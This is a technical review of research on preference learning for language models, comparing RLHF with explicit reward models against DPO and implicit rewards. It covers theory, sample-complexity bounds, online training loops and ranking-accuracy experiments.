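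None of these rules uses what a reward model might correctly infer about C from its similarity to A or B. HyPO's summarisation win rates were still below PPO's, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that their theory may not explain all the benefits of online RLHF. One explanation they suggest is that a separately learned reward function may generalise better.

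## Theory: why a separate reward model can help when the data are the same

Scoring a policy's new responses with the reward model provides no new information about what raters prefer, because the scores depend only on the stored comparisons, the network's starting weights and the training procedure. Swamy and colleagues connect this to the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Processing data can lose information about their source but can't add any. Fitting a reward model and sampling from a policy are both forms of processing. DPO works on the comparisons directly, so one would expect it to do at least as well as PPO-style RLHF.

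In practice, methods that train on their own samples usually perform better, although in principle PPO doesn't need its own samples. Given the reward model, one could compute the optimal policy by working backwards from every finished response to the tokens that lead to it. If the reward model and the policy can represent the same rewards, PPO and DPO reach the same set of policies under exact optimisation.

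### The gap under controlled conditions

Swamy and colleagues tested whether this advantage remains when the two methods have almost the same setup. They trained Pythia models to summarise posts. The explicit reward model started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint as the policy, learned from the same comparisons and had one extra linear layer. Both runs used the DPO loss with the same settings and number of updates. The offline run trained on the human comparisons. In the online run, the policy wrote 25 summaries for each prompt in that data set, the reward model ranked them, and the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked summaries formed a new training pair.

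With GPT-4o as the judge, the online run's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed roughly constant with smaller fractions of the training data. A round of online training with no new human labels also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO. The online pairs, each made from the best and worst of 25 summaries, probably also differed more in quality than typical human-labelled pairs.

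They then tested several explanations. Adding new prompts and nearly tripling the training set barely changed the win rate, which counts against the idea that extra samples simply make optimisation easier. To test whether reward models benefit more than policies from varied data, they built a narrow data set in which the fine-tuned model wrote every summary and GPT-4o chose the winners. Online training still improved the offline DPO policy, but online training from the fine-tuned model now only matched offline DPO.

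They also doubt that weak regularisation explains the whole gap. All their runs used the same regulariser, and HyPO still performed worse than PPO despite its extra KL penalty.

### The generation-verification argument

One explanation starts from the premise that judging an answer is often simpler than producing one. Checking a completed sudoku takes a few passes over the grid, while solving one can take a long search. If the same is true of summarisation, a simple function can describe what makes a summary good, but the policy that writes good summaries is complicated.

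The argument also requires that training find simple functions from fewer examples. Swamy and colleagues rely on evidence that large networks trained by gradient descent tend towards simple functions, for reasons that researchers still dispute. Counting the possible functions wouldn't show an advantage for the reward model, because the two networks can represent equally many.

If both premises hold, a modest number of comparisons is enough to find a good, simple reward. Reinforcement learning then looks for the optimal policy for that reward. RLHF therefore searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while DPO searches among all policies. Swamy and colleagues prove that DPO would find the same policy as RLHF if it could search only the smaller set, provided the policy network can represent the optimum. They know of no practical way to impose this restriction except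 by training a reward model and then optimising a policy against it.

DPO also fits a reward, so it might seem able to find the simple function too. But its reward is a sum of token log-probabilities, and a good policy's probability for a token depends on everything that could follow. With $\beta = 1$ and a uniform reference policy, the optimal policy chooses token $a$ after the partial text $s$ with probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$, where

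$$Q(s,a) = \log \sum_{y \text{ beginning with } s,a} e^{r(x,y)}$$

An explicit reward model has to learn only $r$, the score of the finished text, from the comparisons, while DPO has to learn $Q$ from them. RLHF then finds the policy that follows from $r$ by generating and scoring as many samples as the developer's compute allows. The samples add no information about the raters, but they let computation replace some of the comparisons that would otherwise be needed.

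Swamy and colleagues report three results that support this explanation. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries almost as well as one of the policy's size, and a much larger one did no better, which suggests that judging summaries is fairly simple. They also predicted that the online advantage would disappear on tasks where judging is as hard as writing. With two-word summaries, online training improved the offline policy's win rate by only about 1%. When summaries were instead rewarded by ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a human-written reference, online training gave no improvement, although another pass of offline DPO still raised the score slightly.

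Other explanations also predict the last two results. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full-length ones, so a data set covers them better. Shortening the summaries therefore reduces DPO's coverage problem as well as the difficulty of writing. For ROUGE-L, the reward model isn't given the reference summary of a new post, so it can't score new summaries accurately, and an inaccurate reward model would not help on any task.

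The results on the narrow data set are also hard to explain with the hypothesis. Judging summaries was still easier than writing them, yet online training from the fine-tuned model did no better than offline DPO when the stored summaries came from that same model. Online training helped only after the policy had moved away from the model that wrote the data. This suggests that much of the benefit depends on where the responses come from.

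### Ranking well without generating well

A related argument is that implicit rewards rank responses less accurately because the same network must also learn to generate good ones. Swamy and colleagues use a version of it to explain why implicit rewards were less accurate than explicit ones on held-out comparisons. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that the argument fails.

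They call a reward a verifier with margin $\delta$ if it scores every correct response at least $\delta$ above every incorrect one. Their Theorem 1 shows that an implicit reward can meet this standard even though its policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$\pi(\text{correct} \mid x) \le \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{correct} \mid x)\; e^{\delta/\beta}$$

The construction multiplies the reference probability of every correct response by $e^{\delta/\beta}$, leaves the incorrect ones unchanged, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. The implicit reward of a correct response is then exactly $\delta$ higher than that of an incorrect one. If the reference policy answers correctly once in a billion attempts, with $\beta = 1$ and $\delta = 4$, the new policy ranks every pair correctly but gives a correct answer only about once in 18 million attempts.

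To test this, they used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but no known method finds a valid one quickly in every network. They trained explicit and implicit reward models from Pythia-1B on pairs of routes, one valid and one invalid. On unseen networks, the implicit reward model had an accuracy of 0.993 and the explicit one 0.980. The policy that defines the implicit reward did not generate a single valid cycle, even for the networks in its training set.

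This refutes the claim that a network must learn to generate good answers before it can rank them. The theorem doesn't establish how many comparisons an implicit reward needs to become accurate, but the experiment shows that an implicit reward can do well on at least one task where good answers are hard to generate. Razin and colleagues instead attribute the usual accuracy gap to implicit rewards depending more on the exact tokens in a response.

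The claim that RLHF finds better policies still stands, because DPO's product is a policy for generating responses, and one that recognises valid cycles but can't write them is of little use. But the experiment doesn't show that PPO would have done better. PPO can reinforce a valid cycle only after the policy has written one. And if an explicit reward model scored correct responses 4 and incorrect ones 0, the exact optimum of the KL-regularised objective at $\beta = 1$ would be the same one-in-18-million policy.

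### When one of the networks is too limited

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares RLHF and DPO under unlimited preference data and exact optimisation, but does not assume that the reward model and the policy network can represent the same rewards. It distinguishes four cases, according to whether the reward model can represent the true reward and whether the policy network can represent the optimal policy.

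For example, suppose the reference policy gives A, B and C a probability of one third each, their true rewards are 0, 6 and 6, and $\beta = 1$. Suppose also that a limited network can't distinguish A from B, so a limited reward model must give them equal scores and a limited policy must give them equal probabilities. The table shows the value of the KL-regularised objective under the true reward; the untrained policy's value is 4.00.

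| Reward model | Policy network | RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate | Adequate | 5.60 | 5.60 |
| Adequate | Limited | 5.00 | 4.65 |
| Limited | Adequate | 4.65 | 5.60 |
| Limited | Limited | 4.65 | 4.65 |

RLHF does better than DPO when the reward model is adequate but the policy is limited. In one example, raters prefer C to A 99.8% of the time and C to B 50% of the time. If the policy can't distinguish A from B, DPO fits it to the average win rate, about 75%. That corresponds to a reward gap of only 1.1 and gives C a probability of 0.60. The average reward of A and B is 3 points below C's, so the best policy with this limitation gives C a probability of 0.91. RLHF averages the rewards themselves, whereas DPO averages win rates, which can't exceed 100% however bad A is.

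New samples wouldn't help DPO here because the limited policy always writes A and B equally often, which keeps the average win rate at 75%. Shi and colleagues prove that online DPO can fail to close the gap even with a sampling scheme designed to bring its objective close to RLHF's.

When the reward model is limited and the policy is adequate, DPO does better. The reward model makes the same averaging error, and reinforcement learning then optimises the policy for the wrong scores. DPO has no separate reward model, so it avoids this error and finds the optimal policy, which splits almost all its probability between B and C.

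If both networks have the same limits, RLHF and offline DPO do equally well, as in the last row. Shi and colleagues construct another case in which online DPO beats both, but it has more information because it receives true preference labels for its new samples. If both networks are inadequate in different ways, either method can win.

Shi and colleagues think the policy is usually the weaker part, because it has to learn the token-level function $Q$. But the reward model could also be the weaker part, since developers sometimes make it much smaller than the policy. InstructGPT, for example, paired a reward model of 6 billion parameters with a policy of 175 billion.

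The experiments for these cases used GPT-2 Large, an old model with 774 million parameters, and treated an existing harmlessness classifier as the true reward. The policy was weakened by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF beat online DPO when the reward was accurate and the policy was weakened. Online DPO won when the reward model was weakened, whether or not the policy was too.

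### How many comparisons each method needs

Both networks can be adequate and still need different amounts of data. Shi and colleagues prove this for responses of two tokens. The reward for the first token depends on only $k$ of its $d$ features, so a method that looks for a reward with few active features can find it from relatively few comparisons. The optimal probability of the first token also depends on how good the second token is likely to be, and that can involve all $d$ features. With $n$ comparisons, the squared errors in the learned rewards are of order

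$$\text{explicit reward: } \frac{k\log d}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{DPO: } \frac{d}{n}$$

Ignoring constants, DPO's error is about 14 times as large as a separate reward model's when 10 of 1,000 features matter, and about three times as large when 50 matter. The second case is closer to the only measurement Shi and colleagues cite, in which an effective reward model used 4% to 8% of its features.

This theorem is the best formal support for the idea that a simple reward needs less data, but it is narrow. The fast rate for the explicit reward requires an estimator limited to $k$ active features, which is impractical to compute at scale. The practical version has an error bound of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. The lower bound on DPO's error applies only when $n$ is at least of order $d^2$, and in that range the practical version's bound is no better than $d/n$. Ordinary reward-model training uses neither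 estimator, so the theorem applies to language models only if gradient descent is similarly biased toward simple rewards.

Experiments with the same GPT-2 model give the theory some support. Shi and colleagues trained explicit and implicit rewards on between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons, labelled for either safety or overall quality. As the amount of data fell, the explicit reward outperformed the implicit one on both.

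In an earlier analysis by Nika and colleagues (2024), *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, RLHF does not always have the smaller error bound. As Shi and colleagues summarise it, with linear rewards the bound on the statistical error is of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ for RLHF and $d/(\beta n)$ for DPO, where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ the number of comparisons. DPO's bound is larger for small data sets but falls faster, and it drops below RLHF's at about $n = d/\beta^2$, or around 100,000 comparisons with 1,000 features and $\beta = 0.1$. The exact crossing point is unreliable because these are upper bounds without their constants, but they suggest that an advantage from reward modelling could fade as data accumulate. Swamy and colleagues' hypothesis also predicts this, although they saw no narrowing in their data.

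### Repeated sampling with new labels

If someone labels the policy's new responses, each round adds information and there is no longer a puzzle to explain. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) analyse this loop for DPO in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. In each round, the current policy generates pairs of responses, raters label them, and DPO fits a new policy to the new pairs while keeping the original reference policy. The analysis assumes Bradley-Terry preferences and a policy whose log-probabilities are linear in known features, up to normalisation.

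The better the current policy, the more often it writes responses that the optimal policy would also write, and the more its next batch reveals about them. Let $r_k$ be the distance between the policy's parameters and the optimal ones after round $k$, and $C(r)$ the worst coverage constant of any policy within distance $r$ of the optimum. Apart from constants and logarithms, Kim and colleagues show that

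$$r_{k+1}^2 \approx \frac{C(r_k)}{n}$$

In the worst case, $C(r)$ grows like $e^{2r}$. If it does, and the batch size and constants together make the divisor 400, four successive rounds reduce the distance from 3 to 1.00, 0.14, 0.06 and 0.05. The first round does badly because the starting policy covers the target poorly, but later rounds draw their batches from the improved policies. If all four batches came from the starting policy, the distance would be about 0.50, and matching the online result would take about 360 batches.

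In general, to reduce the error to $\varepsilon$, offline learning can need on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons, where $C$ is the coverage constant at the starting distance. If the scale of the rewards is fixed, online DPO needs about the larger of $C\log(1/\varepsilon)$ and $1/\varepsilon^2$. Both methods need roughly $C$ comparisons before they can learn much. Kim and colleagues also propose drawing half of each batch from a fixed distribution that spreads evenly over the features, which removes the dependence on $C$ and needs only two rounds.

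The offline lower bound applies to every method that learns only from comparisons of the starting policy's responses, including PPO with a reward model trained once on those comparisons. This theory therefore explains why new labels help, but not why a separate reward model would help.

Kim and colleagues also analyse a loop in which a fixed reward model scores the new responses and the policy learns to match the score differences. Scores have no random labelling noise, so the error can fall like $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt{n}$. However, the guaranteed error bound never falls below the reward model's error. Repeated sampling brings the policy closer to the reward model's optimum, which may not be the raters' optimum.

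The main experiment used a fixed reward model to label the responses of Llama 3 8B Instruct. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark that compares answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 32.0% to 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% over three rounds of online DPO. Three passes of offline DPO reached 41.3%.

### When the loop becomes unstable

Repeated training can also go wrong if each round measures its KL penalty from the previous round's policy rather than the original one. With the same reward model throughout, $K$ rounds of exact optimization produce a policy proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{Kr/\beta}$, which is equivalent to dividing $\beta$ by $K$. In the earlier example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, five rounds at $\beta = 1$ would give the best response a probability of 0.98, compared with 0.34 after one. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, REBEL, which works this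 way, peaked at 43.8% on AlpacaEval after three rounds and fell to 42.9% after five. A version that subtracts part of the reward already learned reached 44.1% after five rounds and was still improving, though the differences are small.

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* analyses such loops for IPO without assuming that preferences follow Bradley-Terry. The setting $\alpha$ is the weight of the current policy in the next round's reference policy, and $\lambda$ is the share of samples that come from the current policy. Both range from 0 to 1. As before, a smaller $\tau$ means a weaker penalty.

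If preferences run in a circle, the policy may never settle. Suppose raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability $\tfrac12 + a$. When the policy favours A, most of its samples are A, so the next round rewards C, which beats A. The round after that rewards B. If the original reference policy and the fixed source of samples both give the three responses equal probability, the balanced policy is unstable whenever

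$$\alpha^2 + \frac{a^2\lambda^2}{3\tau^2} > 1$$

With 75% preferences and only the policy's own samples, the loop oscillates if $\tau$ is below about 0.14 when the reference policy is fixed ($\alpha = 0$), or below about 0.33 when $\alpha = 0.9$. If each round fully replaces the reference policy ($\alpha = 1$), the loop oscillates for any value of $\tau$. The paper also proves that for any set of preferences, the loop converges to a single policy if $\alpha$ and $\lambda/\tau$ are small enough.

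When preferences form a consistent ranking, the policy can collapse onto the best response. At $\alpha = 1$, that response gains on the others in every round until it has all the probability. At lower values of $\alpha$, other responses keep some probability, but their share approaches zero as $\lambda/(\tau(1-\alpha))$ grows. Kim and colleagues' convergence result is consistent with this because their loop keeps the original reference policy and their preferences follow Bradley-Terry.

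Simulations based on HelpSteer, a data set of rated responses, showed both oscillation and collapse. They used 118 sets of four responses with circular preferences and 4,924 with consistent rankings. Some of the circular preferences probably arose because the set-up chose a rating criterion, such as helpfulness, at random for each pair. The simulations give little indication of how soon a real model would oscillate or collapse, because they updated tables of four probabilities for 3,000 rounds, whereas Kim and colleagues trained language models for three to five rounds.

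## Ranking tests: which reward generalises to unfamiliar responses

A ranking test compares explicit and implicit rewards without generating text. Researchers train both on the same preference pairs, starting from the same language model, then measure each reward's accuracy, which is the share of new pairs where it scores the preferred response higher. Ties get half credit, so guessing gives 50%.

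Since the two rewards are trained on the same comparisons, a gap in accuracy must come from how they represent the reward or from the training settings. For PPO, the test shows how well the reward model might score new responses that the policy generates. For DPO, ranking a pair wrongly means training has made the worse response more likely relative to the better one.

### A small deficit off distribution

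Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic comparison in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, using Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. They trained both rewards on one of three datasets: UltraFeedback (GPT-4's choices between responses from several language models), Chatbot Arena (users' votes) or HH-RLHF (human raters' judgments of conversations). They then tested how well each reward ranked held-out pairs from its own dataset and pairs from five others, including summaries and long answers to questions.

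On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the explicit and implicit rewards were about equally accurate. Both averaged about 77% over the nine combinations of model and dataset, and the explicit reward was more accurate in 52% of the runs. On the other datasets, the explicit reward averaged 66.3% and the implicit one 63.5%, and the explicit reward was more accurate in more than 90% of the runs. Lin and colleagues report that, over all their settings, the implicit reward was less accurate by 3 points on average and by 7 points at most. It sometimes did worse on unfamiliar data even when it had done better on familiar data. With Gemma 7B trained on HH-RLHF, for example, it led by 3.6 points in distribution and trailed by 2 points on the other datasets.

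The result is less uniform than the 90% figure suggests, because that figure appears to count averages over the five unfamiliar datasets. In the separate results for Gemma 2B, the explicit reward did better in 11 of the 15 pairings of a training dataset with an unfamiliar one. The implicit reward did better in the other four, each time by less than 1.5 points, while its largest shortfall was 5 points.

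A new dataset usually changes both the prompts and the responses, so Lin and colleagues also varied them separately, using Gemma 2B. For a prompt shift, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. For a response shift, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts but had two versions of Llama 3 8B write new responses, which GPT-4 compared. The explicit reward was more accurate in both tests. The response shift is closer to what happens during PPO, when the policy starts to write answers unlike those in the preference data.

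### How one training step affects an unseen response

Razin and colleagues attribute the difference to how each reward uses the network. A language model converts text into a hidden representation, a long list of numbers from which it predicts the next token. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar representations. An explicit reward is a weighted sum of the numbers representing the whole prompt and response, $r(x,y) = \langle u, h_{x,y}\rangle$, where $h_{x,y}$ is the representation and $u$ holds the weights.

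Their analysis assumes that training leaves the representations unchanged and adjusts only the final layer. For the explicit reward, that layer is $u$. For the implicit reward, it is the matrix that turns representations into token probabilities. One gradient step on a stored pair then changes the explicit reward of an unseen response $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$ by

$$\Delta r_{\text{explicit}} = \eta\, g\, \big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\; h_{x,y_w} - h_{x,y_l}\big\rangle$$

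where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is a positive weight, larger when the reward currently orders the pair wrongly. The unseen response gains if its representation is more like the winner's than the loser's. Its exact words matter only through that representation.

The implicit reward's formula is easiest to follow when every response is a single token:

$$\Delta r_{\text{implicit}} \approx \eta\, g\, \beta^2 \langle h_{\bar x}, h_x\rangle \Big(\mathbb{1}[\bar y = y_w] - \mathbb{1}[\bar y = y_l] - \pi(y_w \mid \bar x) + \pi(y_l \mid \bar x)\Big)$$

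Here $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the two tokens are identical and 0 otherwise. Suppose raters preferred "yes" to "no", and the policy currently gives these words probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3. For the same prompt, the bracket is 0.9 for "yes", −1.1 for "no" and −0.1 for every other word. "Sure" and "never" therefore lose the same amount, although they have opposite meanings. An explicit reward would raise "sure" and lower "never" if their representations resemble those of "yes" and "no" respectively. The implicit reward behaves like the policy with free logits in the A, B, C example, where training on A and B left C's logit unchanged.

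With longer responses, the change in the implicit reward is a sum over every pairing of a position in the unseen response with a position in a stored one. Each term multiplies the similarity of the two contexts by a coefficient

$$\rho = \mathbb{1}[\bar v = v] - p(\bar v) - \bar p(v) + \sum_t p(t)\,\bar p(t)$$

where $v$ and $\bar v$ are the tokens at the stored and unseen positions, and $p$ and $\bar p$ are the policy's next-token probabilities there. Terms for the winner count positively and those for the loser negatively.

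Suppose "yes" and "sure" each have probability 0.45 at both positions, with the remainder spread thinly over other words. Then $\rho$ is about 0.5 if both responses contain "yes", and about −0.5 if one contains "yes" and the other "sure". Training on a preferred "yes" can therefore lower the reward of a response that uses "sure" to mean the same thing. The effect is strongest when two words are natural substitutes, because each is then probable where the other appears.

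### Theorem 2 and the agree/disagree test

Razin and colleagues' Theorem 2 formally contrasts explicit and implicit rewards in the one-token case. It assumes fixed representations, one-token responses in the training data, a small enough learning rate, and a reference policy identical to the starting model. Both rewards must also be able to rank every training pair correctly.

Under these conditions, both rewards fit the training pairs perfectly. On pairs of tokens that never appeared in training, the implicit reward's accuracy is exactly 50%, however long training continues. All such tokens start with an implicit reward of zero, and for any given prompt their rewards always change by the same amount, so they stay equal.

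The explicit reward can generalise better if the representations are well organised. Let $u^*$ be the smallest weight vector that scores every training winner at least one point above its loser. After enough training, the explicit reward correctly ranks every new pair that $u^*$ ranks correctly. This guarantee is weak if the representations of good and bad responses are jumbled together.

Theorem 2 assumes one-token responses, which limits how far it applies to ordinary text, where new responses reuse many of the words in old ones. Razin and colleagues also cite a result by Im and Li that implicit rewards can generalise well to new prompts if the test responses appeared in training, so the weakness in the theorem concerns new wording in responses rather than new prompts.

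Razin and colleagues also ran a test with full sentences, using prompts that ask whether a model agrees with a statement. They wrote four preferred responses expressing agreement, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four rejected ones expressing disagreement, such as "My judgement: never". They trained explicit and implicit rewards from four models of roughly 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on 80 prompts, this time adjusting all layers.

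The explicit and implicit rewards both ranked the original responses perfectly, including on 40 new prompts. The researchers then reworded the responses, using phrases such as "My response would be certainly" for agreement and "I lean toward nope" for disagreement. The explicit rewards' accuracy stayed at 1, while the implicit rewards' accuracy fell to 0.022 on the training prompts and 0.019 on the new ones.

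An accuracy of 0.02 is much worse than guessing, and means that the implicit rewards ranked the disagreeing response higher almost every time. The choice of phrases may have contributed. The new agreeing responses begin with "My", as did half of the rejected training responses, so training probably made that opening less likely. With other phrases, the accuracy might have been closer to 0.5. Even so, if an opening word can reverse the ranking, the implicit reward has learned little about agreement.

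### Rewording, translation and a change of domain

Razin and colleagues then trained both rewards on ordinary preference data, using 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs and six instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, with three runs per model. To test sensitivity to wording, they had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the held-out responses with as little word overlap as possible, or translate them into French or Spanish. They also tested the rewards in a different domain, using pairs about maths and code. In a second experiment, they reversed the arrangement and trained on 1,000 pairs from the maths dataset RewardMATH.

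| Training pairs | Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out UltraFeedback | 0.752 | 0.646 |
| UltraFeedback | Reworded or translated | 0.665 | 0.602 |
| UltraFeedback | Maths and code | 0.621 | 0.720 |
| RewardMATH | Held-out RewardMATH | 0.971 | 0.972 |
| RewardMATH | Maths from another source | 0.988 | 0.515 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 0.505 | 0.517 |

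The first two rows fit the theory. Razin and colleagues explain the in-distribution gap by noting that held-out responses also use different words from the training responses. The implicit reward trailed by 11 points on English paraphrases but by only 3 to 5 on translations. That would make sense if the harm comes from words that could replace each other in the same context, since a French word is rarely a probable continuation of an English sentence.

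In the third row, the implicit reward is 10 points ahead. The theory doesn't predict this lead, only that the explicit reward should have no special advantage when the subject changes as well as the wording. The average also combines quite different results. On maths pairs from RewardBench, a public collection of ranking tests, the explicit reward scored 0.513, close to guessing, while the implicit reward scored 0.737. On code, the explicit reward scored 0.754 and the implicit reward 0.830. On RewardMATH, both scored 0.59.

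On real data, the gap between the explicit and implicit rewards was largest when they were trained on maths. Both were almost perfect on held-out RewardMATH pairs, but on RewardBench's maths pairs the implicit reward fell to near chance while the explicit one scored 0.988. Neither could rank chat responses, where their accuracies were between 0.43 and 0.49. On code, the implicit reward did better, scoring 0.740 against the explicit reward's 0.604.

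Razin and colleagues also tested two other possible causes with Llama 3.1 8B. An explicit reward uses only the representation of the finished response, while an implicit reward also depends on the representations of its unfinished parts. To test whether this difference mattered, they trained an explicit reward on the average representation over all tokens. They also trained an implicit reward without the reference policy. The pattern stayed the same in both tests, and with other learning rates and values of $\beta$.

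### Why the two sets of results differ

Most of Lin and colleagues' unfamiliar datasets contain chat responses, summaries or answers in ordinary prose. They differ a lot in wording but less in subject, so Razin and colleagues' theory predicts the modest lead for explicit rewards that Lin and colleagues found. Maths and code are further from the training data.

This distinction doesn't explain all the results. Lin and colleagues also tested Gemma 2B on RewardBench's reasoning category, which covers maths and code. After training on UltraFeedback, the explicit reward scored 83.0% and the implicit reward 71.7%, the opposite of Razin and colleagues' result. The explicit reward also scored higher after training on HH-RLHF (70.3% to 65.0%), but the implicit reward scored higher after training on Chatbot Arena (73.6% to 62.0%).

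The amount of training data may explain the disagreement. Razin and colleagues used 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs, while Lin and colleagues used roughly 100,000. Chatbot Arena is the smallest of Lin and colleagues' three training datasets, with 22,000 conversations compared with 115,000 for HH-RLHF. In these four cases, the implicit reward did better on reasoning with small training sets and the explicit reward did better with large ones. This pattern is only suggestive, because the content of the datasets, the models and the number of training passes also differ.

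Training-set size could also explain the different results in distribution. With 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs, the explicit reward led by 11 points on average. With the larger set, it led by less than 3 points for both Gemma models and had no lead for Mistral. The explicit reward also did better in Shi and colleagues' experiments with GPT-2 Large when comparisons were scarce. Testing both rewards from the same starting models at several training-set sizes, on paraphrases as well as maths and code, would show whether the lead shrinks in one place and reverses in the other.

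### Results on public benchmarks

Public benchmarks usually rank finished models trained on different data, so a model's rank is weak evidence about the form of its reward. In *RewardBench* (2024), the original version of that benchmark, DPO models did well except on test sets taken from older preference datasets. Their accuracy fell clearly when the evaluation left out the reference policy. A DPO model learns its preferences as changes from the reference policy, so its raw probabilities also reflect how likely a response was under that policy. The drop is compatible with Razin and colleagues' ablation, which removed the reference policy from training as well as evaluation.

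*RM-Bench* (2024) has a more controlled comparison, which favours the implicit reward. It uses 13-billion-parameter models from the Tulu 2.5 series, with explicit and DPO versions trained on the same datasets. The DPO versions were more accurate for all four datasets compared. The explicit versions scored 60.1%, 56.9%, 54.1% and 52.2% on this benchmark, which focuses on subtle differences in content and on style. The paper suggests that the reference policy gives the DPO reward its advantage. Razin and colleagues' ablation counts against that as a general explanation, since their implicit rewards kept their lead on distant domains without a reference policy.

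Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2* from new human prompts instead of reusing those from existing evaluations, and reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. They report that scores on the new version correlate strongly with performance in later use.

*RMGAP* (2026), which tests reward models across diverse preferences, includes one DPO model, Tulu 3 8B. Its implicit reward ranked 55.4% of pairs correctly, against 68.0% for Skywork-Reward-V2, an explicit reward model also built on Llama 3.1 8B. When picking the best of several responses, Tulu was right 31.1% of the time and Skywork 46.6%. These results are a good reason not to use an arbitrary DPO model as a judge. They don't establish how much of the gap comes from the reward being implicit, because Tulu is a chat model, Skywork was built to score responses, and the two learned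 from different data.

### Generative judges and rewards for single steps

A generative reward model is a language model that reads a prompt and response, followed by a question such as whether the answer is correct. Its reward is the probability it gives to "Yes". Like an implicit reward, it uses token probabilities and needs no extra output layer, but Razin and colleagues found that it behaved much like an explicit reward. After training on UltraFeedback, its accuracy was 0.714 in distribution, 0.666 on reworded or translated responses and 0.616 on maths and code. After training on RewardMATH, it scored 0.918 on RewardBench's maths pairs, compared with 0.515 for the implicit reward.

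The generative model's output token is always the same word, so the response's wording affects the reward mainly through the model's representation of the text. An implicit reward instead adds up the probabilities of the response's own tokens. The weakness therefore comes from adding up those probabilities, not from using a language model's probabilities at all.

Implicit rewards have also become popular in maths training as process rewards, which score each step of a solution. Training a process reward normally requires someone to label the steps, but an implicit reward is already a sum over tokens, so developers can train it on finished solutions and read off each step's share. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, argue that this leaves the step scores poorly determined. If a failed three-step solution should have a total reward of −3, the scores (−1, −1, −1)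 and (2, −5, 0) fit equally well, but the first set penalises every step equally and the second penalises only the middle one.

Their alternative keeps the log-ratio but trains its average over every prefix of a solution to be high if the solution eventually succeeded and low if it failed. They compared this prefix-trained reward with a DPO reward and an explicit one in two tests. In the first, they used each reward to choose among solutions written by the model that had supplied its training data. In the second, they used each reward to locate errors in ProcessBench, a benchmark whose solutions had an unfamiliar format. The table gives the accuracy of the chosen solutions in per cent and the error-location score (F1, out of 100).

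| Base model | Choosing: explicit | Choosing: DPO | Choosing: prefix-trained | Locating: explicit | Locating: DPO | Locating: prefix-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 27.1 | 26.3 | 28.1 | 38.2 | 27.8 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 47.3 | 46.7 | 46.8 | 45.3 | 42.4 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.3 | 7.7 | 8.6 | 27.3 | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 19.7 | 19.9 | 20.7 | 37.7 | 31.9 | 38.3 |

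The DPO reward was within a point of the explicit reward on familiar solutions, but on the unfamiliar format it was 3 to 10 points behind for three of the four models. The prefix-trained reward, which is also implicit, matched or beat the explicit reward on the unfamiliar format for all four. A different training target can therefore reduce the weakness considerably, at least for maths problems with checkable answers. The two tests also differ in task, so the DPO reward's losses may come partly from having to score single steps.

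### What accuracy leaves out

Accuracy measures only which response scored higher, but PPO also uses the size of the difference. If a reward model gives nearly equal scores to everything the policy writes, the advantages are close to zero and the policy barely changes. In earlier work, Razin and colleagues proved that low reward variance slows this kind of training.

They therefore also measured the reward margin, which is the absolute difference between the two scores in a test pair divided by the standard deviation of all scores in that test set. After training on UltraFeedback, explicit rewards had larger margins than implicit ones, with 1.01 against 0.81 in distribution, 0.98 against 0.76 on reworded or translated responses, and 0.81 against 0.73 on maths and code. Explicit rewards also had larger margins after training on RewardMATH.

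A larger margin is useful only if the ranking is right, and the margin doesn't show whether the better response scored higher. On RewardBench's maths pairs, the explicit reward trained on UltraFeedback had a margin of 1.09 and an accuracy of 0.513. PPO could learn quickly from such a reward, but the reward would rank pairs like those wrongly about half the time.

Ranking tests also use a fixed set of responses, while PPO steers the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highest. In the A, B, C example, a reward model could have perfect accuracy on a test without C and still overrate C enough to make the policy worse than the untrained one. A few badly overrated responses can therefore greatly harm the policy while barely changing average accuracy.

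A DPO policy that ranks responses accurately doesn't necessarily generate good ones. In the Hamiltonian-cycle test, the implicit reward correctly identified valid routes that its policy could not produce, and Tang and colleagues found that a policy's ranking accuracy doesn't predict the quality of its responses. An implicit reward can still be used to score new samples. When Lin and colleagues used both kinds of reward this way in repeated DPO training, the explicit reward produced the better chat model.

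## Training experiments: the effect of learning from the model's own samples

Training experiments compare policies by the quality of the responses they generate. In 2024, Tang and colleagues used their comparison of offline and online IPO to test five explanations for why training on a policy's own samples works better.

### One loss, two sources of responses

They simulated the human raters so that they could assess responses from many stages of training. To do this, they trained a gold preference model with 11 billion parameters on the original human comparisons and treated its choices as the true preferences. They used it to relabel every stored pair and later to evaluate the trained policies. All the models belonged to T5, an older family of language models from Google.

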